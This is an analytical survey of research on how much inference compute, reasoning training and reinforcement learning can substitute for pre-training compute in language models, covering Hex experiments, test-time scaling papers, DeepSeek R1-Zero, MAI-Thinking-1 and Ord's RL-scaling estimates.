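Many scaffolds work by using more computation on each task. Researchers have separately studied how much of this inference compute is needed to replace a given amount of training compute.

The cleanest early answer comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a board game in which two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, so extra compute can go toward either training the network or searching a larger tree.

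Jones trained about 200 networks, always with searches of 64 nodes (positions in the search tree), and then had some of them play with searches of 1 to 512 nodes. On a 9×9 board, a network needed about 15 times as much compute at play time to maintain the same strength for each tenfold reduction in training compute. Jones had thought of compute at play time as much cheaper than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation was that search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it across all of them.

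At this rate, replacing one 100-fold generation takes 15 × 15 = 225 times as much inference compute, and replacing two takes about 50,000 times as much. Jones varied the amount of search by a factor of only 512, which at the same rate is worth a 200-fold increase in training compute, or slightly more than one generation.

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) repeated the Hex experiment and added published results on language models. The table converts their findings from orders of magnitude into multiples.

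| Setting | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute | Generations saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, weak play | 10× | about 40× | 0.5 |
| Hex, strong play | about 40× | about 13× | 0.8 |
| Programming contests, ten submissions allowed | 10× | about 28× | 0.5 |
| Programming contests, every attempt checked | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 1.5 |
| Most language tasks (a forecast) | 10× | 10× to 100× | 0.5 |
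| Tasks with a chain of reasoning steps (a forecast) | 100× | 100× to 1,000× | 1 |

In Hex, the rate at which search replaces training depends on how good the player already is. For players near the top, a bigger network could not reach perfect play without search, so each unit of search replaced much more training. At perfect play, the trade-off disappeared.

The largest figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is the least reliable. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted a curve to AlphaCode's results and extended it over twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in it. On mathematics problems, they found that accuracy levelled off after enough attempts, even when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

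They thought that combining techniques could save only a factor of 100 to 1,000 in training compute, because most techniques interfere with each other. So they suggested in 2023 that GPT-4 with enough inference compute could imitate a model larger than any in existence, at least on some tasks. They put the likely gain at about one GPT generation. This estimate fits Heim and Koessler's claim if a generation means a 100-fold increase in training compute, but not if it means a 10-fold increase.

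### A small language model against one 14 times larger

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested two ways for a language model to use extra compute when answering questions. They used one of Google's PaLM 2 models and 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. In the first method, a version of the model that they had fine-tuned for the purpose revised its own earlier answers. In the second, the model searched among possible solutions with the help of a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution.

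"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" (Snell et al., 2024) sorted problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the base model solved each one in 2,048 attempts, then picked the best way to use compute at each level. Easy problems benefited most from repeated revision, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. Matching the method to the difficulty did as well as having a verifier pick the best of many independent answers, with as little as a quarter of the compute.

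The comparison model had about 14 times as many parameters. The researchers assumed it was pre-trained on the same amount of text, so it would have used about 14 times the training compute, a little over half a generation. The larger model answered each question once, without revisions or search.

To make the comparison fair on cost, Snell and colleagues gave both sides the same total compute over the model's lifetime. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, against six for each token in training. If the larger model has *M* times as many parameters, the smaller one can spend the compute it saved in training on more inference, by a factor of

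*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

where *R* is the number of tokens that the larger model would generate over its lifetime, divided by the number of tokens in pre-training. With *M* = 14, the small model can afford 258 times as much inference compute per question when *R* is 0.16, 63 times as much when *R* is 0.79, and only 16 times as much when *R* is 22.

The small model did better than the larger one on easy and intermediate problems, and on some harder ones when usage was light. When usage was heavy, the larger model did better on hard problems. On the hardest problems, extra inference compute helped very little, and the larger model was the better use of compute.

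Several choices in this comparison favour the small model. The larger model had none of the same enhancements. It also had more parameters but no more training text, which is not the most efficient way to scale up pre-training. And Snell and colleagues didn't count the compute used to judge how hard each problem was, which took thousands of attempts in their set-up.

Later work compared models further apart in size. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, when its use of inference compute is tuned. If both models had been trained on the same amount of text, the difference in size would equal 1.3 generations of pre-training compute. But the best strategy depended heavily on the process reward model that guided the small model, so part of the ability came from a second trained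 model, whose compute is not reflected in the parameter counts.

No fixed amount of computation at the time of use can replace a given amount of pre-training compute. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that no strategy was best everywhere. The amount needed also falls as people find better strategies. The Decoder's *Researchers let Claude Code discover AI scaling algorithms that humans probably wouldn't have designed* describes rules, written by a coding agent, for deciding when to start, continue or abandon a line of reasoning. With these rules, models used about 70% fewer tokens than with a majority vote over 64 answers and were just as accurate.

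### Hard problems and the choice of an answer

Probability partly explains the results on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, 64 of them will include a right answer 99.9% of the time. If the model solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts will include a right answer only 0.6% of the time, and a 50% chance would take about 7,000. A better-trained model may have a higher chance on each attempt, which is why pre-training keeps its advantage on problems that the smaller model almost never solves.

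The other obstacle is recognising the right attempt. In the programming contests, limiting AlphaCode to ten submissions cut the possible saving in training compute from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 10. Snell and colleagues found that their revision model changed about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising, so they had to add a vote or a verifier to pick an answer from the sequence.

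Majority voting doesn't need a verifier, but it fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. In 2024 Epoch AI let GPT-4o use up to a million tokens on revisions and votes on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1 probably does more than just elaborate step-by-step prompting*, GPT-4o never came close to o1-preview, an early version of o1. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would still be more than 10 points behind even with $1,000 of output. Reinforcement learning or better training data had probably given o1-preview an advantage that repeated sampling could not provide.

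In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), who work mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured the value of feedback for much newer models. They let models submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it.

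Ordinary users rarely have an answer key, so the smaller figure is closer to what they can expect. Even that figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a question as solved if any submission was right. Scores on most benchmarks fell when they counted only the first or last submission. The gap between the two conditions was much smaller in software engineering, where a model can run its own tests.

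Villalobos and Atkinson also made an exception for tasks that need specific facts. Without a search tool, a model cannot recover a fact it never learned, however long it reasons.

### Total cost at low and high volume

A developer pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. Take a small model with 10 billion parameters and a larger one with 140 billion, both trained on a trillion tokens. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the small model matches the larger one if it makes 64 attempts at each question, and that each attempt is 1,000 tokens long. Leaving out prompts and the verifier, the operations (FLOP) come to:

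| | Small model, 64 attempts | Larger model, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Each answer | 1.28 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total for 1 million answers | 6.1 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| Total for 110 billion answers | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |

A research group that needs a million answers would use nearly 14 times less compute with the small model than with the large one. The last row uses a scenario from Villalobos and Atkinson, in which 300 million people ask one question a day for a year. In that scenario, the small model uses more than four times as much compute as the large one. The two models use the same total compute at about 780 million answers, which a service of that size would pass on its third day.

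A company with a popular product therefore has good reason to spend more on training to keep each answer cheap. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell models that use little inference compute, and to keep more capable and expensive configurations for their own research or a few customers. Epoch AI later concluded in *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* that developers should spend similar amounts on training and inference if they can trade one kind of compute for the other.

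People with a few valuable problems are best placed to replace training with inference, such as a laboratory trying to prove one theorem or an attacker looking for one flaw in a piece of software. In both cases a computer can often check the result, which removes the problem of choosing among attempts.

### Improving beyond the compute used in training

Older estimates of the exchange rate between pre-training compute and computation at the time of use come with limits on how much of one can replace the other. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that one of these limits no longer applies to some recent models.

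Tillman discusses ways of using compute that a model learns, such as writing a long chain of thought or dividing work among many agents. Suppose reinforcement learning taught a model to reason for up to 100,000 tokens per problem. The model might improve with more tokens only up to that limit, or it might keep improving beyond its training limit, at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation. He thinks o1 and DeepSeek's R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, could not do this, and that leading companies began to master it only within the year before his essay, perhaps only in some fields.

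A few unusually long training tasks shouldn't count, so Tillman sets the boundary at *N*, the amount of compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went on tasks using *N* or less. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, shows how well the earlier trend holds up past *N*. If *f* is the curve that fits performance up to *N*, then performance at a larger amount *C* is

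*f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)]

A slope of 1 means that the old trend continues unchanged, 0.5 means that extra compute brings half of what the trend predicts, and 0 means that it brings nothing.

Tillman acknowledges that nobody outside the companies can calculate these numbers for commercial models, because companies don't publish how much compute they spend on each training task. He expects that in many cases there is no absolute ceiling, or one at 1,000 to a million times *N*, but he hasn't measured this.

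Two of the older experiments do disclose the training limit, and both show some improvement beyond it. Jones trained with 64-node searches and tested with up to 512, eight times as many. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses the Hex results, notes that the training search never changed, so the gains came entirely from compute used during play. Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise after seeing at most four earlier answers, but its answers kept improving over longer chains, in tests of up to 64 revisions.

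Models were therefore improving past the training limit earlier than Tillman's chronology might suggest, though neither case is quite what Tillman describes. A fixed algorithm did the searching in Jones's case, so the network did not learn how to search, and the revision model only ever used its four most recent answers. The claim that something changed recently has to depend on long reasoning and agent work in the leading models.

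McFadyen and colleagues provide the best public measurements of the gains from larger token budgets. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same simple scaffold with far more tokens than usual. When a task exceeded the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table shows the average gain across models from raising the token budget above the usual maximum.

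| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

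Gains on the two software tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. On HealthBench, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference, which is clearer evidence that extra computation can fail to help. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while later ones generally kept gaining at larger budgets. This is consistent with newer models extrapolating better, but the set had only 12 problems, and the newer models may instead have been trained on longer tasks.

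Spending can also rise because models are attempting larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from spending more on compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task. The AI Security Institute's data at least partly fit the larger-task explanation. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task.

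Running many agents at once is another way to use more compute than a model worked with in training. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other, and that 10,000 agents worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had trained with anything like 10,000 agents. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that large groups mainly finish more work sooner, and that their advantage on harder problems often shrinks very quickly as the group grows.

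If Tillman is right, the older exchange rates change mainly in how far they extend. Villalobos and Atkinson expected no trade-off to span more than a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, as long as new techniques behaved like those they had studied. A learned method that keeps working far beyond its training could break that condition without making each unit of inference compute more valuable.

The slope matters as much as the ceiling. If Jones's rate applied to a language model and performance rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, using 1,000 times *N* at a slope of 1 would be worth about 350 times as much training compute, or 1.3 generations. At a slope of 0.5, it would be worth only about 19 times as much, or 0.6 of a generation. In either case, the model trained on 100,000 tokens per problem would have to spend 100 million tokens on a single question, so only people with few questions could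 use the gain.

A larger model may extrapolate too, which would leave the small one no closer to it. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Newer models aren't always larger, and post-training had also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training. But extra tokens did not make up for whatever the older models lacked. In The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, each model could use up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five tested, levelled off, apparently at the limit of its ability, while the company's newer Mythos Preview levelled off only after completing most of the attack.

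## Reasoning models compared with the models they were built from

A reasoning model and the model it was built from share the same pre-training, so comparing them is one way to isolate the effect of post-training. Any difference in their scores comes from the later training and the longer answers it teaches the model to write. Converting that difference into pre-training compute also requires scores from plain models of other sizes.

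### Reading the gain off a curve

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated this gain for early reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For each family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, they fitted a curve relating benchmark scores to pre-training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much pre-training compute a non-reasoning model would need to match each reasoning model's score. They then divided that amount by the compute used to train the reasoning model's parent.

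Their curve is a sigmoid, which rises slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again near full marks. This suits test scores better than the straight lines that gave Davidson and colleagues some of their implausibly high numbers. If the curve runs from 0 to 100%, the parent lies on it with score *p*, and the reasoning model scores *p\**, then

log₁₀(CEG) = [logit(*p\**) − logit(*p*)] / *b*

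where logit(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and *b* is the amount by which the logit rises with each tenfold increase in compute. On such a curve, going from 90% to 95% takes as much extra compute as going from 50% to 68%. A small error in a high score can therefore change the estimated gain a lot.

Ho and Berg estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pre-training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. They made similar estimates for two maths tests and other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains were generally equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the original model's training compute.

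Heim and Koessler's claim easily holds if each generation uses 100 times more pre-training compute than the last, since even the top of the range then equals only one generation. If each generation uses only 10 times more, the best results would already count against the claim.

GPT-4o already had ordinary post-training, as did the plain models that people use. The factor of 10 is therefore roughly what reasoning training adds to older enhancements. A base model without any post-training would need a larger gain to reach the same score.

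### Tasks with little or no gain

To check how widely reasoning helps, Ho and Berg also averaged the scores of the reasoning models and of their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark in Epoch AI's collection. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

Reasoning models showed little or no gain over their parent models on a fiction-writing benchmark and on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken. OpenAI also reportedly found that o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o at personal writing and editing. On such tasks, any larger model that beats the parent also beats the reasoning model.

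One explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics. Developers have also put more effort into mathematics than into working out where photos were taken. But the pattern has exceptions. On AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, o1 and two versions of the smaller o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI probably trained with more compute. This comparison doesn't rely on a fitted curve, but it also doesn't show how large the gain was.

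The 10% figure probably understates how much real work gets no benefit. Benchmark writers prefer questions with definite answers because those are easier to mark, and reasoning training also works best on such questions.

### Doubts about the estimate

OpenAI has not said which model o1 was built from, though it was probably GPT-4o. It is less certain that o3, another model in the analysis, was built from GPT-4o, since OpenAI may have used GPT-4.1 instead. For Claude, Ho and Berg relied on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a reasoning model was built from a better model than the one assumed, the method overestimates the improvement from reasoning training.

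Progress in pre-training can instead make the estimated gain too low. Later models in a family usually have both more compute and better pre-training methods, and the fitted curve attributes the benefits of both to compute. This makes extra compute look more effective than it is, so the curve underestimates how much compute it would take to match the reasoning model's score.

The analysis also has few models to fit. Ho and Berg could not fit a good curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, and they lacked compute estimates for Gemini. Some of the models may have seen the test questions during training. Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain, but consider them fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement on at least some benchmarks. The evidence supports a substantial gain more strongly than it supports the specific figure of 9.

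A gain of 100 may also correspond to a pre-trained model that nobody could build. There is not enough suitable text to pre-train a model with many orders of magnitude more compute than the largest ones of 2025, and using text written by other models might change how scores grow with compute. On tasks where matching a reasoning model would take that much pre-training compute, reasoning training achieved something that developers could not practically have achieved through pre-training, even if the curve gives an equivalent amount of compute.

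### DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model whose base model is known for certain. The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program gave each one a reward, mainly for a correct final result. The program checked mathematical answers against a known solution and ran code on test cases. Training then made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average for its group, and less likely if it was below. The strength of the push depended on the answer's advantage,

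*A* = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If all 16 answers were right or all were wrong, every advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from the question. The method therefore works only if the starting model can already find some right answers.

On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, R1-Zero scored 77.9%, up from 15.6% before the training. With a majority vote over 16 answers, it reached 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer throughout the training. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, both the score and the typical length jumped, so some of the improvement depended on letting the model write more.

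R1-Zero's training settings allow a rough estimate of the compute used for its reinforcement learning. It trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. If every answer had reached the maximum length, together they would have contained 210 billion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion in pre-training. Writing an answer, scoring it and learning from it takes about twice as many operations per token as pre-training does. The reinforcement learning therefore used at most about 3% of the parent model's pre-training compute, which was roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If answers averaged 8,000 tokens, the share would be about 0.6%. Measured in cost, the share would be higher, because chips run less efficiently when they generate text.

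The 62-point rise, though impressive for less than 3% extra compute, overstates what reasoning training adds to a finished chatbot, because R1-Zero started from a bare base model. METR found that even GPT-4's base model did very poorly as an agent. Comparing R1-Zero's successor, R1, with DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, V3, doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training either, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from an earlier version of R1.

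R1 itself went through further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including training on about 800,000 selected examples. These rounds changed some scores far more than others:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 43.2 | 49.2 |
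| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero was already about as good as R1 at competition maths, but much worse at following instructions and giving answers people prefer. A single compute multiple for all of post-training would hide this difference.

Another weakness of this pair is that some of the ability reinforcement learning brought out may have come from OpenAI's models, whose compute is not included in DeepSeek's total. DeepSeek trained V3-Base only on web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding model-generated text, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may have indirectly gained knowledge from those models. They also think its exposure to worked reasoning helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning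 to build on.

### MAI-Thinking-1 and a cleaner starting point

Microsoft tried to exclude this kind of inheritance. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes a reasoning model built on the company's own base model, MAI-Base-1. Microsoft pre-trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens of human-written material, used no model-generated text and tried to filter out any that came from the web. Reinforcement learning began from a checkpoint that had not been trained on any reasoning model's chains of thought.

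The finished model scores 97.0% on AIME 2025, 84.2% on GPQA Diamond and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro. Microsoft graphs the improvement during training but lists only the final scores. In training samples for one AIME problem, an early version guessed at candidate values from numbers in the question and gave the wrong answer. A later version derived four candidates, checked each and rejected the one that broke a condition of the problem.

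This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason at length without copying another company's reasoning model, but weaker evidence about how much plain pre-training the process replaces. After the main pre-training run, Microsoft trained the base model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, weighted towards code, science and mathematics to prepare it for reinforcement learning. This made it better suited to reasoning training than a model pre-trained on an ordinary mix of text.

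The base model also changed during development. When a better one became available, Microsoft AI fine-tuned it on reasoning that the previous version had produced during reinforcement learning, then resumed the training. About a million examples were enough to carry the progress over. Microsoft also trained separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for software and tools, and for helpfulness and safety, then combined them through fine-tuning. MAI-Thinking-1's development is therefore documented, but there is no single earlier model to compare it with.

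Its reinforcement learning may have taken a much larger share of compute than R1-Zero's. The largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 generated answers and the rest updated the model. *MAI-1*, an online technical note, estimates that the main pre-training run took about 3.76 million chip-hours, based on the number of chips and the time Microsoft reported losing to interruptions. The reinforcement learning job would have used as many chip-hours in 32 days. Its chips were newer and spent most of their time generating text, so equal chip-hours would not mean equal numbers of operations. Still, a job of that size is far larger than the reinforcement learning of early reasoning models, which took only a few per cent as much compute as pre-training.

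### Dividing the gain between training and longer thinking

A reasoning model has different weights from the model it was built from, and it generates more text before answering. Only the extra text adds compute to every answer, so it matters how much of the performance gain comes from the new weights and how much from the extra text.

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate how much of the gain comes from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off without changing the model. They first calculated the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off, and attributed it to reasoning training. They then divided the gain with thinking on by the gain with it off, and attributed the result to longer thinking. The two contributions were roughly equal. Because compute gains multiply, an equal split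 of a tenfold gain means a little over threefold from each.

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a different answer from the same data. Ord plotted Claude 3.7's score at each thinking budget against the number of tokens it produced, on a logarithmic scale, and drew a straight line through the points. Claude 3.5 fell slightly below the line. Ord attributed the vertical gap between Claude 3.5 and the line to training, because it compares the two models at the same output length, and attributed the rest of the improvement to writing more.

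| Benchmark | Points from training at equal length | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The main reason for the disagreement is that Claude 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as its parent, Claude 3.5, even with extended thinking turned off. Ho and Berg's calculation counts the benefit of these extra tokens as a gain from training, whereas Ord's counts it as a gain from longer thinking. Ho and Berg mention the extra length as a source of uncertainty but don't correct for it.

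The two analyses also use different units. Ho and Berg split a compute multiple into shares, while Ord splits percentage points. On a sigmoid, the same number of points can represent very different amounts of compute, so the shares could differ even if both analyses counted tokens the same way.

Ord's correction for answer length is an improvement, but it depends on extending a straight line to shorter answers than Claude 3.7 gave. The line can't stay straight indefinitely, because scores can't go below 0 or above 100%. Ord thinks a curved line would still attribute the smaller share of the gain to reasoning training. If Claude 3.7 also had other improvements, that share would be even smaller.

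Neither split means that the parent could have made most of the gain just by writing more. Ord measures the benefit of training at the parent's short length:

total gain = [child, short − parent, short] + [child, long − child, short]

One could equally measure it at the reasoning model's long length:

total gain = [parent, long − parent, short] + [child, long − parent, long]

The second version needs a score for the parent model with a comparable token budget. In Epoch AI's earlier experiment, which comes close to this comparison for a different pair of models, GPT-4o stayed well behind o1-preview on GPQA even with a very large token budget. Training helps a model use extra tokens better, so part of the benefit comes from combining the two and can't be credited to either alone.

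Ord's result matters for replacing pre-training mainly because of the compute needed to run a reasoning model. In the MATH comparison, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the parent model's answers. A plain model with 10 times the parent's pre-training compute would have about 3.2 times as many parameters if its developer increased model size and training text by the same factor, so each token would take about 3.2 times as much compute. If that model matched the reasoning model's score with answers of ordinary length, it would use roughly a ninth of the compute per question. At high volume, that difference could cancel the savings in training compute.

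### Smaller winners and missing larger models

The pairs show that a reasoning model can do far better at mathematics than the model it was built from. On other tasks the benefit varies, and reasoning training can make results worse. In controlled experiments by Boizard and colleagues, the reasoning version beat the plain version of the same model in 28 of 40 combinations of model size, training data and type of task. When the training data covered only mathematics, reasoning training lowered the smallest model's average on general open-ended questions by 23.6 points and the largest model's by 1.6.

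The same experiments provide a check on the one-sided comparison without guesses about which base model a reasoning model was built from. On open-ended maths, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 43.7%, almost the same as a plain model with 7 billion (45.0%). If both were pre-trained on the same amount of text, the gain was equivalent to a little under 5 times the pre-training compute. That is within Ho and Berg's range but below their central estimate, though these models learned reasoning from a teacher model's answers instead of through reinforcement learning.

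The 7B model also took 1.6 times less compute to fine-tune, because its training answers were much shorter. Boizard and colleagues found that at equal training compute, no reasoning model matched a plain one on their main set of tasks. They counted only the compute for fine-tuning models that others had already pre-trained, so their result doesn't show that plain models need less compute overall. It does show that a large gain at a fixed model size can require much more fine-tuning compute.

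Ho and Berg's central estimate is that, on tasks that suit it, a reasoning model matches a plain model with about 10 times as much pre-training compute. Their highest estimates are only 100 times as much. These figures are for early reasoning models, and developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning considerably.

The like-for-like comparison needs a smaller and a larger model, each with and without o1's training. GPT-4o and o1 serve as the smaller pair because they have the same pre-training, and the fitted curve estimates how a larger model would perform without o1's training. The developers' pairs don't include a larger model with that training, and there is no estimate to use in its place. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found in small-scale tests on puzzles that models with more pre-training kept their lead after the same fine-tuning. Comparing o1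 with GPT-4o cannot show whether that happens at the scale of o1, because the two models do not differ in pre-training.

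## Training curves for reinforcement learning

OpenAI got its first reasoning gains with o1, whose reinforcement learning (RL) used very little compute compared with pre-training. Whether developers can repeat those gains by spending more on RL depends on how fast scores rise with RL compute. If a tenfold increase in RL compute helped as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, developers could skip several generations of pre-training compute, but if it helps much less, they will run out of money before they achieve gains that large.

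### Ord's estimate from two OpenAI charts

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimated this rate from charts OpenAI showed when it announced o1 and o3.

The o1 chart has two panels, which plot the model's AIME score against inference compute and RL compute on a logarithmic scale. Each covers roughly a hundredfold increase in compute. The score rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. The RL line is about half as steep, so Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. The o3 chart is roughly consistent with this. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute, three from o1's training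 and one from o3's.

Ord then converted RL into pre-training. From work by Jones and by Epoch AI, Ord took 100 times as much pre-training to be worth about 1,000 times as much inference. That is three orders of magnitude of inference, or six of RL:

100× pre-training ≈ 1,000× inference ≈ 1,000,000× RL

Even at this rate RL was a bargain to begin with, because it started so small. Suppose that o1's RL took 1% as much compute as its pre-training, and that each later model multiplied RL by ten on the same base:

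| RL compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Rise in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. While RL is still a small part of training, a company could therefore pay 9% more for training instead of tripling the cost of every answer. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount. Each tenfold increase after that multiplies the total by nearly ten.

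xAI may have reached that point in July 2025. A chart at the launch of its Grok 4 model showed about as much compute for RL as for pre-training, though it had no numbers. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. They might get one more jump from another tenfold rise, but that would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". By Ord's reckoning, companies had already scaled RL about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. At Ord's own exchange rate, that was worth one generation. A second would require a million times Grok 4's total training compute, or five new data centres the size of xAI's for each of the 200,000 chips in the existing one.

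### Weak points in the slope

OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord had only a few points to estimate a slope from, and that such trends often depend on details outsiders can't see. It advises taking the 10,000 figure "with a grain of salt".

The figure is sensitive to its assumptions even if Ord read the chart correctly. A straight line through 33% and 66% implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,000 times as much RL, while an S-curve running from 0 to 100% implies about 11,000. The conversion to pre-training then magnifies small differences because it doubles the exponent. Jones's results for Hex imply that matching a generation of pre-training takes 225 times as much inference rather than 1,000, which lowers the RL required from a million times as much to about 50,000.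 If a better training method made the RL line twice as steep, RL would be as effective as inference, and matching a generation would take 1,000 times as much RL.

A straight stretch of a chart may also be only part of an S-curve. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, slopes are smaller and less predictable near the start of RL training and near the ceiling than in between. Ord's slope comes from scores between 33% and 66%, which is probably close to the steepest part, so the S-shape is unlikely to have made RL look worse than it was.

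Nearly all of the evidence comes from one maths competition. Ord also checked two other tests, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, on which o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published the amount. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other subjects. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell.

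An exchange rate between RL and inference also applies only to tasks a model could already solve by thinking longer. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *How well does RL scale* (2025), a version of Ord's essay, one commenter argued that the point of RL is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. Epoch AI agrees that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference. Ord accepted that RL has this effect, but replied that models benefit from it mainly by writing longer answers, so someone still has to pay for the extra tokens at every use.

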